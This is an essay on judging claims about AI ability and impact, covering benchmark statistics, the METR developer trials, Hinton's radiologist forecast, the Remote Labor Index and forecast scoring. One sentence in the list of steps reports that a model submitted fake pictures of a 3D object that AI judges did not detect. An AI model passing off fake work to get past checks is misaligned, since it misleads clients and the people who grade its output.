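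Suppose a company reports 20 successes in 20 tries. A model that fails with probability *f* would manage this with probability (1 − *f*)^20, which falls to 5% when *f* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. A firm that used the model to pay 1,000 invoices could get about 140 of them wrong. To show at the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the company would need 299 successes without a failure.

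These figures assume that the company reported every try. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 tasks without a mistake, so a company that ran ten such demonstrations would have a 73% chance of getting at least one perfect recording to publish. The tasks also have to resemble the ones the buyer cares about. Success on twenty tidy invoices from one supplier is weak evidence that the model can handle a handwritten bill from another.

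After checking the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. This is the right way to study reliability on that problem, but it can't show how the models would do on other problems.

### When earlier hype hides a real success

OpenAI's exaggerated claims about Erdős problems in October 2025 are a reason to distrust its word, but a published proof can be checked without relying on it. An evaluator might have learned to expect only one in ten of OpenAI's mathematical announcements to be true. If nine outside mathematicians then endorse a proof, and they would do this for 90% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 90, and the chance that the announcement is true rises from 10% to 91%. A successful check in Lean would raise it further.

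Critics of the May announcement mostly avoided this mistake. Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" before listing his doubts. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* accepted the proof as a historic moment, but argued that to show the new model was a leap forward, OpenAI had to show that older models could not have done the same. A mathematician had got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could use, to reproduce the result.

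That is a good objection to the claim that the new model was a big improvement. The claim that AI can do this kind of mathematics becomes stronger if a public model can do it too. But the repeat was an easier task than the original, because the person running it already knew that the conjecture was false, while most mathematicians had been trying to prove it true.

Newport raised a different doubt, comparing AI companies to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Proofs are unusually easy to check, which is a reason to limit the claim to mathematics but doesn't make the proof any less sound. Bloom judged the two announcements separately. He publicly corrected OpenAI's staff in October 2025, and seven months later he put his name to the paper confirming the company's result.

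## Separate what a model can do from what happens when people use it

Most of a model's abilities have little effect until people use them, and the effect then depends on much besides the model. For example, hospitals can hire more radiologists in the same year that software learns to read chest X-rays. Proving theorems is an exception, because the work is done once somebody has checked the proof.

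People tend to treat a claim about what a model can do as a forecast about jobs, partly because they associate most occupations with a single task. Someone who thinks of radiologists as people who read scans may expect a machine that reads scans to replace them. The writer Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast, which he thinks has clearly come true, from the prediction that it would transform the world. He questions the second by asking where the economic growth and job losses are.

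Each side can therefore cite true facts that don't answer the other. One person may predict job losses from a record benchmark score, and another may dismiss the score because the job market is healthy, but neither fact proves the conclusion drawn from it. Even layoffs blamed on AI may not result from what it can do. Newport quotes an article that presented Microsoft's 2025 job cuts as a result of advances in AI, but the company had spread the cuts across divisions such as gaming to free up money for AI investments.

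### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hinton combined a prediction about what software would be able to do with advice that made sense only if hospitals would then need fewer radiologists.

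The advice was bad. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since then, and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Hinton's claim about what AI would be able to do has held up better. Knowable Magazine credits him with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds doctors' performance. A Spanish radiologist quoted in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* is more cautious, saying that AI reads emergency chest and bone images about as well as an ordinary radiologist but less well than a specialist.

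In the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. The first was that demand for scans is elastic, meaning that people want more of them when they become cheaper. As AI helped radiologists work faster, hospitals did more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists. The second was that he knew too little about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans. Most radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures.

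Cheaper reading probably explains only part of the growth in demand. If reading makes up 30% of the cost of a scan and AI halves reading time, the scan becomes 15% cheaper. But hospitals would have to do twice as many scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy, and a 15% price cut rarely doubles sales. Quiroz-Gutierrez also mentions an ageing population and wider health insurance, which would have increased demand even without AI.

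The tools have also saved less time than that so far. One company says its software saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. In an eight-hour shift, a 14% rise in scans would cancel out that saving. Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but says he doesn't know whether there will be fewer radiologists. He expects call-centre workers to lose their jobs, because making calls cheaper to answer won't lead people to call much more often about their bills. His interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple questions now let their staff spend longer with the remaining callers. If so, demand for the staff's time can grow without more calls.

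Commentators have used Hinton's failed forecast to support claims it has little to do with. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) responds to the forecast by citing a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists take the images, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret them. Townhall, a conservative website, cites the forecast as a reason not to regulate AI. Somebody might want regulation because a model could help criminals break into a bank, for example, and a mistake about the demand for scans is almost no evidence of whether it could.

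### What programmers felt and what METR measured

In the best-known trial of AI in real work, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. METR's researchers describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it.

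The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average. On tasks assigned by coin flip to allow AI, they could use any AI tools or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't appear to help merely by producing more code. The effect was the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI forbidden, minus one.

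| Source of the estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

At these averages, a job that takes a developer 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the developer would believe it had taken 80. That gap is a strong reason to distrust even sincere testimonials. The slowdown itself is less certain, since its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. It also comes from developers who knew their projects unusually well, fewer than half of whom had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that their results don't show that AI is useless in other work, or that later models won't speed up the same developers.

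METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the newcomers (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

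Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If one task in ten is like that and the other nine take two hours either way, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps that one task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. People have both overstated and understated the result. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* that some posts claimed METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, although it had moved from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less.

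Time saved is also different from value added. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported increase in speed from AI was threefold, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. A researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed one. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

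### More code, a little more software

Large gains in coding can produce much smaller gains in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all of them wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

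Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both start at 1 and matter equally, the standard formula with that elasticity is:

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

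Tripling the code without any more human effort raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, so models that write code even faster would add little. But a model that people trusted to review code could remove much of the limit, so the effect may not stay small.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall, but people's total use of new apps during each app's first three months did not rise. The new apps may be worse, or users may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, and it can measure quality only indirectly.

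The headline of LeadDev's article on the study, *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026), overstates the sceptics' case. The article reports a 20% increase in releases with agents that work alongside a developer, which is a gain unless the releases got worse. They may have, since *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers at other organisations, where review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than the gains. Some programmers are getting far more done, though. Epoch AI analysed OpenAI's public code for its Codex tool and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. Those time estimates came from AI models, so they are rough.

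### What the Remote Labor Index counts

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses real paid work, but it still measures what AI can do. It contains 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each comes with the brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good.

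Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 achieved the later score, almost twice the runner-up's 21.3%.

The index's score can rise without any freelancer losing a client, although its name, "automation rate", suggests that AI has taken over 41% of some body of work. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. The share of projects that AI completes can also differ from the share of pay they represent. The best agent in 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total fees because most of them were cheap. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, has said that AI may soon do all remote work faster and cheaper than people, but the score supports only part of that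 forecast.

Other evidence from the same month shows how much the setting matters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. Both companies have an interest in that result, but it at least describes what clients bought.

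### Why effects don't always lag

Effects can also come sooner or be larger than people expect. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for AI companies' revenue was only about half the true figure, which Epoch AI estimates had grown 4.8-fold in a year. Lowering that forecast on the assumption that effects lag would have made it less accurate.

The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. About 0.6% did, up from roughly 0.4%. Some who gave the highest forecasts had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract far more attention.

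Revenue can grow ahead of other effects because customers pay for a tool while they are still finding out whether it helps. Revenue growth is therefore good evidence that people want AI but weaker evidence that AI has made them more productive, so each effect should be forecast separately.

Layoff counts also miss some of AI's effects on work. Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American companies, all Anthropic customers and so not a representative sample. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that only two of the companies had fully automated a job and laid someone off, but two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut back on contractors, while ten had hired people because of AI. One manager complained that employees saved ten hours a week and used the time to walk their dogs.

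### From ability to effect

An evaluator can separate a model's ability from its effects by asking what has to happen for one to lead to the other. In most claims about work, five steps connect the two.

1. **Reliability.** The model has to succeed often enough on the cases that actually come in, including the messy ones.
2. **Cost.** The price has to include failed attempts. Testers for the Remote Labor Index let an earlier Fable model spend up to $150 per project, according to ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If a model spent that much every time and succeeded in 41.3% of its attempts, each acceptable result would cost $363. That is more than the $200 median fee, though less than the average fee of $633.
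3. **Checking.** Somebody has to be able to tell good work from bad for less than the model saves. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges on the index, they overrated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project the model had submitted fake pictures of a 3D object, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file.
4. **Demand.** If the claim is about output, somebody has to want the extra work. If it is about job losses, demand has to grow too little to use up the time saved.
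5. **Permission.** Laws, insurers, managers and staff can all stand in the way. The American public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Qubit reports that automation ordered from above often stalls because experts don't want to build their own replacements.

The following example is based on Hinton's remark about call centres and uses invented numbers. Suppose a company employs 200 people to answer questions about bills, and someone claims that by December 2028 it will employ at most 100 of them because a model does the rest of the work. The evaluator first estimates the probability that the model can do this work, then the probability of each later step, assuming that everything above it in the table has happened as the claim requires.

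| Step | Question | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can a model answer the company's billing questions correctly in a test? | 95% | 95% |
| Reliability | Does it do nearly as well with real callers? | 80% | 76% |
| Cost | Is it cheaper than the staff, counting calls it has to hand over? | 90% | 68% |
| Checking | Can the company catch wrong refunds and false promises cheaply? | 75% | 51% |
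| Demand | Can 100 people do the remaining work, even if calls get longer? | 60% | 31% |
| Permission | Do regulators and managers allow the change in time? | 70% | 22% |

Someone can be 95% sure that a model can answer the questions and still think the job cuts have only a 22% chance of happening. A company that sells such models could quote the 95% figure and a union the 22% figure, even if they agreed on both.

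Multiplying the probabilities works only because each one assumes that the steps in the rows above it have happened. If the evaluator had estimated each step separately, multiplying would treat the steps as independent, which they rarely are. For instance, a very reliable model needs less checking, and managers will approve it more readily. If the same six numbers were separate estimates, the chance that every step happens could be anywhere from zero to 60%, the smallest of the six.

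A long chain can also make almost any effect look unlikely. If the evaluator split permission into five approvals and gave each a 90% chance, the probability of getting permission would fall from 70% to 59%, though nothing about the company had changed. The evaluator should ask whether the effect could happen with a link missing. Managers might hand the calls to a model that makes too many mistakes and accept the complaints. If there is a 10% chance of something like that whenever the chain breaks, the total probability rises from 22% to about 29%.

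## Put a probability on the claim and have it scored

The call-centre example assumed a 95% chance that a model could answer the company's questions. For a real claim, an evaluator has to estimate the probability, starting from how often similar claims came true and adjusting for each piece of evidence, then write it down so that somebody can score it later.

### From a base rate to a probability

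Suppose someone claims that today's best models can reconcile a small firm's monthly accounts correctly at least nine months in ten. About half of similar claims have held up, so an evaluator starts at 50%. A study then reports that a small model from 2024 failed at the task. The evaluator thinks this old model had an 80% chance of failing if today's best models can do the task, and 95% if they can't.

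If half of 200 claims like this one are true, the old model would fail for 80 of the 100 true claims and 95 of the 100 false ones. The claim is true in 80 of those 175 failures, so the study lowers the evaluator's probability only from 50% to 46%.

Now suppose the model that failed was the best one available, and several teams had spent weeks on its prompts and tools. A capable model might fail under those conditions 10% of the time, and a model without the ability might fail 90% of the time. The probability of the claim then falls from 50% to 10%. A newspaper could report either study as "AI fails at bookkeeping".

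The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 80/95, or 0.84, for the old model's failure and 10/90, or 0.11, for the frontier model's. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again only if it is independent of the others. Five independent failures with a ratio of 0.84 would reduce a probability of 50% to 30%. But if five teams tested the same old model in the same way, they would nearly always get the same result, so the last four studies should hardly change the evaluator's estimate.

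We can estimate how often a model fails a test it is capable of passing by running it repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems. GPT-5 solved 134 of them at least once but only about 85 in a single run, so one run failed on about 37% of the problems GPT-5 could solve. Eight runs together solved about 123, so all eight failed on only 8% of the problems it could solve. If the probability that GPT-5 can solve a problem starts at 50%, one failed run would reduce it to 27%, and eight would reduce it to 8%.

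The same data show why a weaker model's failure counts for less. Of the 165 problems that some model had solved at least once, GPT-5 missed 19% in all 32 of its runs, while the smaller o4-mini missed about 42% in 20 runs. These figures count a single lucky success as ability, so they suit claims that a model has done something once better than claims that it does it reliably.

Without such data, the evaluator has to guess, and should then check whether the guesses matter. The table shows the bookkeeping example with one input changed at a time.

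| Inputs | After the old model's failure | After the frontier model's failure |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 46% | 10% |
| Starting estimate of 20% | 17% | 3% |
| Starting estimate of 70% | 66% | 21% |
| Capable models would fail more often (90% and 30%) | 49% | 25% |
| Models without the ability would fail less often (85% and 75%) | 48% | 12% |

After the old model's failure, the answer is always close to the starting estimate, so the evaluator should spend any extra time on the base rate. After the frontier model's failure, the answer depends heavily on whether a capable model would fail 10% or 30% of the time, and asking the testers what they tried would help settle that. None of these inputs matters to a firm that would act on any chance above 2%, like the bank protecting itself from break-ins, because every number in the table is above 2%.

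### Extrapolate a score from more than one starting point

If the claim is about a future benchmark score, the recent trend is usually a better starting point than a count of old claims. But a score can't go above 100%, so adding the same number of points every year soon gives an impossible forecast. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2.0% to 40.7% over 2025. Adding another 38.7 points each year would give 79% at the end of 2026 and 118% a year later.

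Forecasters avoid this by extrapolating the log-odds of the score, which have no upper or lower limit:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

A score of 2% has log-odds of −3.89 and a score of 40.7% has −0.38, a rise of 3.51. Another rise of the same size gives 3.14, a score of 96%. Each rise multiplies the ratio of solved to unsolved problems by 34.

The starting point makes a large difference, though. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 24% by the end of 2024, according to the company's own test. When Epoch AI tested o3, its best result was 18.7%. Epoch AI also measured the 40.7% at the end of 2025.

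| Score taken as the end of 2024 | Growth in the odds over 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0%, before o3 | 34 times | 96% |
| 18.7%, o3 as tested by Epoch AI | 3.0 times | 67% |
| 24%, o3 as tested by OpenAI | 2.2 times | 60% |

According to Todd, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026, so the forecast from the lowest baseline was by far the closest. That doesn't make the lowest baseline the right one in general. Starting from 2% treats o3's sudden jump as part of a normal year and assumes that 2026 will bring another, while starting from o3's score assumes that it won't. Nobody knew at the end of 2025 which was right, so the honest approach was to calculate both forecasts and treat the difference between them as uncertainty.

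The same jump had misled people a year earlier. The analyst who wrote up Epoch AI's survey predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by December, and later admitted overreacting to o3's release. The survey's respondents made a milder version of this mistake. Their median forecast was well below the eventual score before o3 came out and somewhat above it afterwards.

An evaluator should also check that the scores cover the same problems, which these do not. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version of the benchmark, released on June 12, 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In the main set of 300, it corrected 123 problems and removed five. A model that gave the right answer to a faulty problem could have been marked wrong in 2025 and right in late 2026. If a fifth of the old problems were impossible to get right, the 40.7% score would have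 been 51% of the sound ones, and the odds would have grown 15-fold by September rather than 23-fold. Progress would still have been very fast. The errors also affect Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate that about 20% of the problems were beyond the models of the day, which assumed an error rate of at most 10%. Some of those problems may simply have had the wrong answer in the key.

It also matters who has seen the problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the main set. If its models had learned those answers, they should do much worse on the other 53, whose solutions Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 and 42% of the 53, a gap that could be due to chance. On the hardest problems, the model did better on those with held-back solutions.

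When a trend in benchmark scores breaks, the scores usually stall. The best score on record can't fall, but it can stop short of 100% if some questions are faulty, or if companies lose interest and stop publishing results. A trend is also a poor guide to what happens when its causes change, for example if companies can no longer afford to keep increasing their computing power. Revenue and user numbers can stall too, but they can also collapse.

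### Give a range

A forecast of a quantity needs a range as well as a best guess. For an 80% range, there should be a one-in-ten chance that the true value falls below it and a one-in-ten chance that it falls above. Prediction markets produce such ranges as a by-product. In Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question about the benchmark's hardest problems, traders at one point gave a 30% chance to a score of 60–70% by the end of 2026, 27% to 70–80% and smaller chances to other scores. Their prices implied an 80% range of roughly 48% to 85%. Under rules set in advance, a revised set of problems would count if it was about as difficult.

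People tend to make ranges too narrow because they start with a best guess and consider only small departures from it. Someone who reached 60% by extrapolating from o3's score may allow for slightly more or less progress than last year, but forget that o3 might have been the wrong starting point.

Past forecasting errors give some guide to how wide a range should be. For the four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey that had percentage scores, the typical miss multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.9. If future misses follow a bell curve of that width in log-odds, an 80% range around a best guess of 60% runs from 40% to 77%, and 94% is far outside it. Around a best guess of 96%, the range is 91% to 98%. A range given at the end of 2025 had to allow for both baselines, so it should have run from about 40% to 98%, which would have correctly reflected how little was known on this question.

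The survey's respondents did this better than people usually do. Across its seven questions about quantities, 77% of their 80% ranges contained the true value. The share varied by question, from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for AI companies' revenue. Because each question had a single outcome, which many respondents' ranges contained or missed together, this amounts to seven tests of the group, even though respondents gave hundreds of ranges.

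### Score the forecast

The most common measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better for both. The table scores the 2022 tournament's forecasts that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and adds a forecaster who said 50%.

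| Forecast | Brier score, since it happened | Log score, since it happened | Brier score if it had not | Log score if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Even chance, 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both groups did badly on this question. For comparison, *Foresight Arena* (2026) quotes average Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and about 0.121 for the general public on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions.

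The two rules score extreme mistakes differently. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, but the logarithmic score has no limit, and someone who gave an event a 0% chance would score infinity if it happened. If "pure fantasy" meant 1%, its logarithmic score would be 4.6. Under either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

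The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now favour the experts by about 79% to 21%. That is well short of proof that the experts were better forecasters, and someone might have picked this question because the result was surprising.

On a single question, the worse forecaster can get the better score most of the time. Suppose 70% of a group of events happen, and Ana gives each one 70% while Ben gives each one 90%. When an event happens, Ben scores 0.01 and Ana scores 0.09, so Ben wins seven questions in ten. When it doesn't, Ben scores 0.81 and Ana scores 0.49. Ana is better by 0.04 per question on average, but she would need about 84 independent questions to have a 98% chance of being ahead. Questions about AI progress are far from independent, so a forecaster who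 answers only those would need many more. Mixing in other subjects and choosing questions that have answers within weeks both help.

Ranges need a score too, because a yes-or-no question can miss a wild guess at the top of a range. Forecasters can use a rule called pinball loss. For the top of an 80% range, the penalty is 0.9 for each point the outcome is above it, or 0.1 for each point the outcome is below it. The FrontierMath score was 94%, so a top of 77% would have received a penalty of 15.3, and a top of 98% a penalty of 0.4. The weights are reversed for the bottom of the range, so a bottom of 40% would have received a penalty of 5.4. The rule therefore penalizes needlessly wide ranges, but it penalizes confident errors much more.

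Anyone can build a public forecasting record by entering a contest. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces one that opens in early 2027 with about 35 questions. Metaculus will also post AI forecasts on all of them, so entrants can compare their forecasts with the AI ones, though 35 questions are too few to tell with much confidence whether Ana or Ben forecasts better. A private spreadsheet also works if a colleague keeps a copy and fills in the outcomes.

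### What makes forecasts better

The best evidence on improving forecasts comes from a tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament* (Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) reports that volunteers were randomly assigned to different conditions, and that training in probability and working in teams each improved accuracy. The training taught people to look for comparable past events and to average several estimates. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), a later paper from the same project, reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11%.

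Selecting good forecasters made a larger difference. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. These results come from questions about politics and economics. Skill in those fields does not guarantee skill in others, as superforecasters' poor score on the olympiad question shows.

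People can practise calibration on their own. An evaluator could write 80% ranges for 20 quantities that are easy to look up, such as last year's best scores on unfamiliar benchmarks, and count how many contain the answer. A well-calibrated person should get about 16, and would get 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. Someone who gets 10 should make the next 20 ranges much wider and count again.

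Breaking a question into parts makes it easier to see where an estimate comes from. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% and gave separate reasons about the number of viruses, the time needed for trials, whether people would use nasal sprays, and whether anyone counts colds accurately enough to detect the change. A reader who knows about nasal sprays can dispute that part without disputing the rest. As in the call-centre example, it is best to keep the chain short.

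Averaging is the cheapest improvement. For any group of forecasters and either outcome,

average of their Brier scores = Brier score of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

In their dispute over biology papers, Ana gave the claim 30% and Ben gave it 80%. If the claim turns out true, they score 0.49 and 0.04, an average of 0.265, while the average of their forecasts, 55%, would score 0.2025. If it turns out false, their scores average 0.365 and the 55% forecast scores 0.3025. Lower scores are better, so the 55% forecast beats their average score by 0.0625 either way. Averaging can still do worse than the better of the two forecasters, but it doesn't require knowing in advance who that is.

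Combining forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares, which is why it did not correct the 2022 tournament participants' underestimates of AI. Adding people or programs that forecast badly doesn't help either. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a combined team of the ten best AI forecasters in a Metaculus tournament almost matched human professionals, while a team of all 274 did worse than the professionals by 12 points per question.

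### What AI forecasters add

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model with a scaffold that makes it search for evidence, estimate base rates and combine several attempts. These systems improved quickly during 2026. In Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. The professionals led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer results, which Wilson published on December 1. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would appear about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still held the top four places in the ranking and six of the top ten.

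Such a result doesn't prove that the two are equal. Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for the spring comparison runs from the bots being 4.87 points worse to 2.37 points better. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so showing that a lead of 1.25 points was real would take about eight times as many questions.

Other comparisons have had similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions can be answered from sports databases or climate records, and that AI systems may be copying market prices.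 Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but copying is a serious possibility when a question comes with a market price.

AI forecasting helps an evaluator mainly by saving time. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that takes a skilled forecaster a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. Anyone can now get a second opinion of this sort. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Autocast, a Metaculus tool that gives a forecast on almost any question.

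These weaknesses matter particularly for claims about AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. Telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI will progress quickly doesn't fix the problem, because the forecaster then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would lead to. About a year earlier, AI forecasters had also done significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about how likely one thing is if another happens. Every row of the call-centre table after the first is a conditional question.

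AI forecasts can also be far too high. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop, such as infections in an epidemic. They scored whether generally stronger models were more accurate, from −1 (always less) to +1 (always more). The score was −0.62 for simulated epidemics, but +0.61 when growth followed a straight line before a similar fall. For real measles outbreaks in the United States, stronger models were more accurate two weeks ahead (+0.64) but less accurate 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

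The stronger models recognised the growth and raised the top of their ranges, but left the bottom where it was. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. In one of the experiments, a simulated strategy game, the stronger models scored better on yes-or-no questions under the Brier rule, but their ranges were worse. Someone who asks an AI forecaster about a company's revenue in 2029 should therefore ask for the whole range and, separately, what could end the growth.

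Writing down one's own probability before asking an AI forecaster keeps its answer from becoming the starting point. If the two probabilities differ widely, the evaluator can compare the reasons and base rates behind them. The evaluator can also quickly check the forecaster's consistency by asking for the probability that the claim is true and, in a new conversation, the probability that it is false. The two answers should add up to 100%.

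### Does a number pretend to know too much?

Some people object that numbers give false precision to questions whose meaning is unsettled, and they are right about "language models understand language". A probability of 60% for that sentence could reflect doubt about what models do or about what "understand" means, and no result could score it. Averaging over the meanings makes things worse. Suppose "AI can do research" has an 80% chance of being true if it means carrying out a given study, and a 10% chance if it means choosing a good question. An evaluator who thinks the two meanings are equally likely might report 45%, which is wrong for both. The evaluator should restate the claim separately for each meaning, give each version its own probability, and give no number for the original sentence.

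Once a claim is clear, leaving out the number makes the judgement vaguer without making it more modest. One reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%, and the writer can later claim to have meant either. Precise probabilities also carry information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded hundreds of thousands of forecasts from the intelligence agencies' tournament to match the verbal categories that analysts use, which made the forecasts less accurate.

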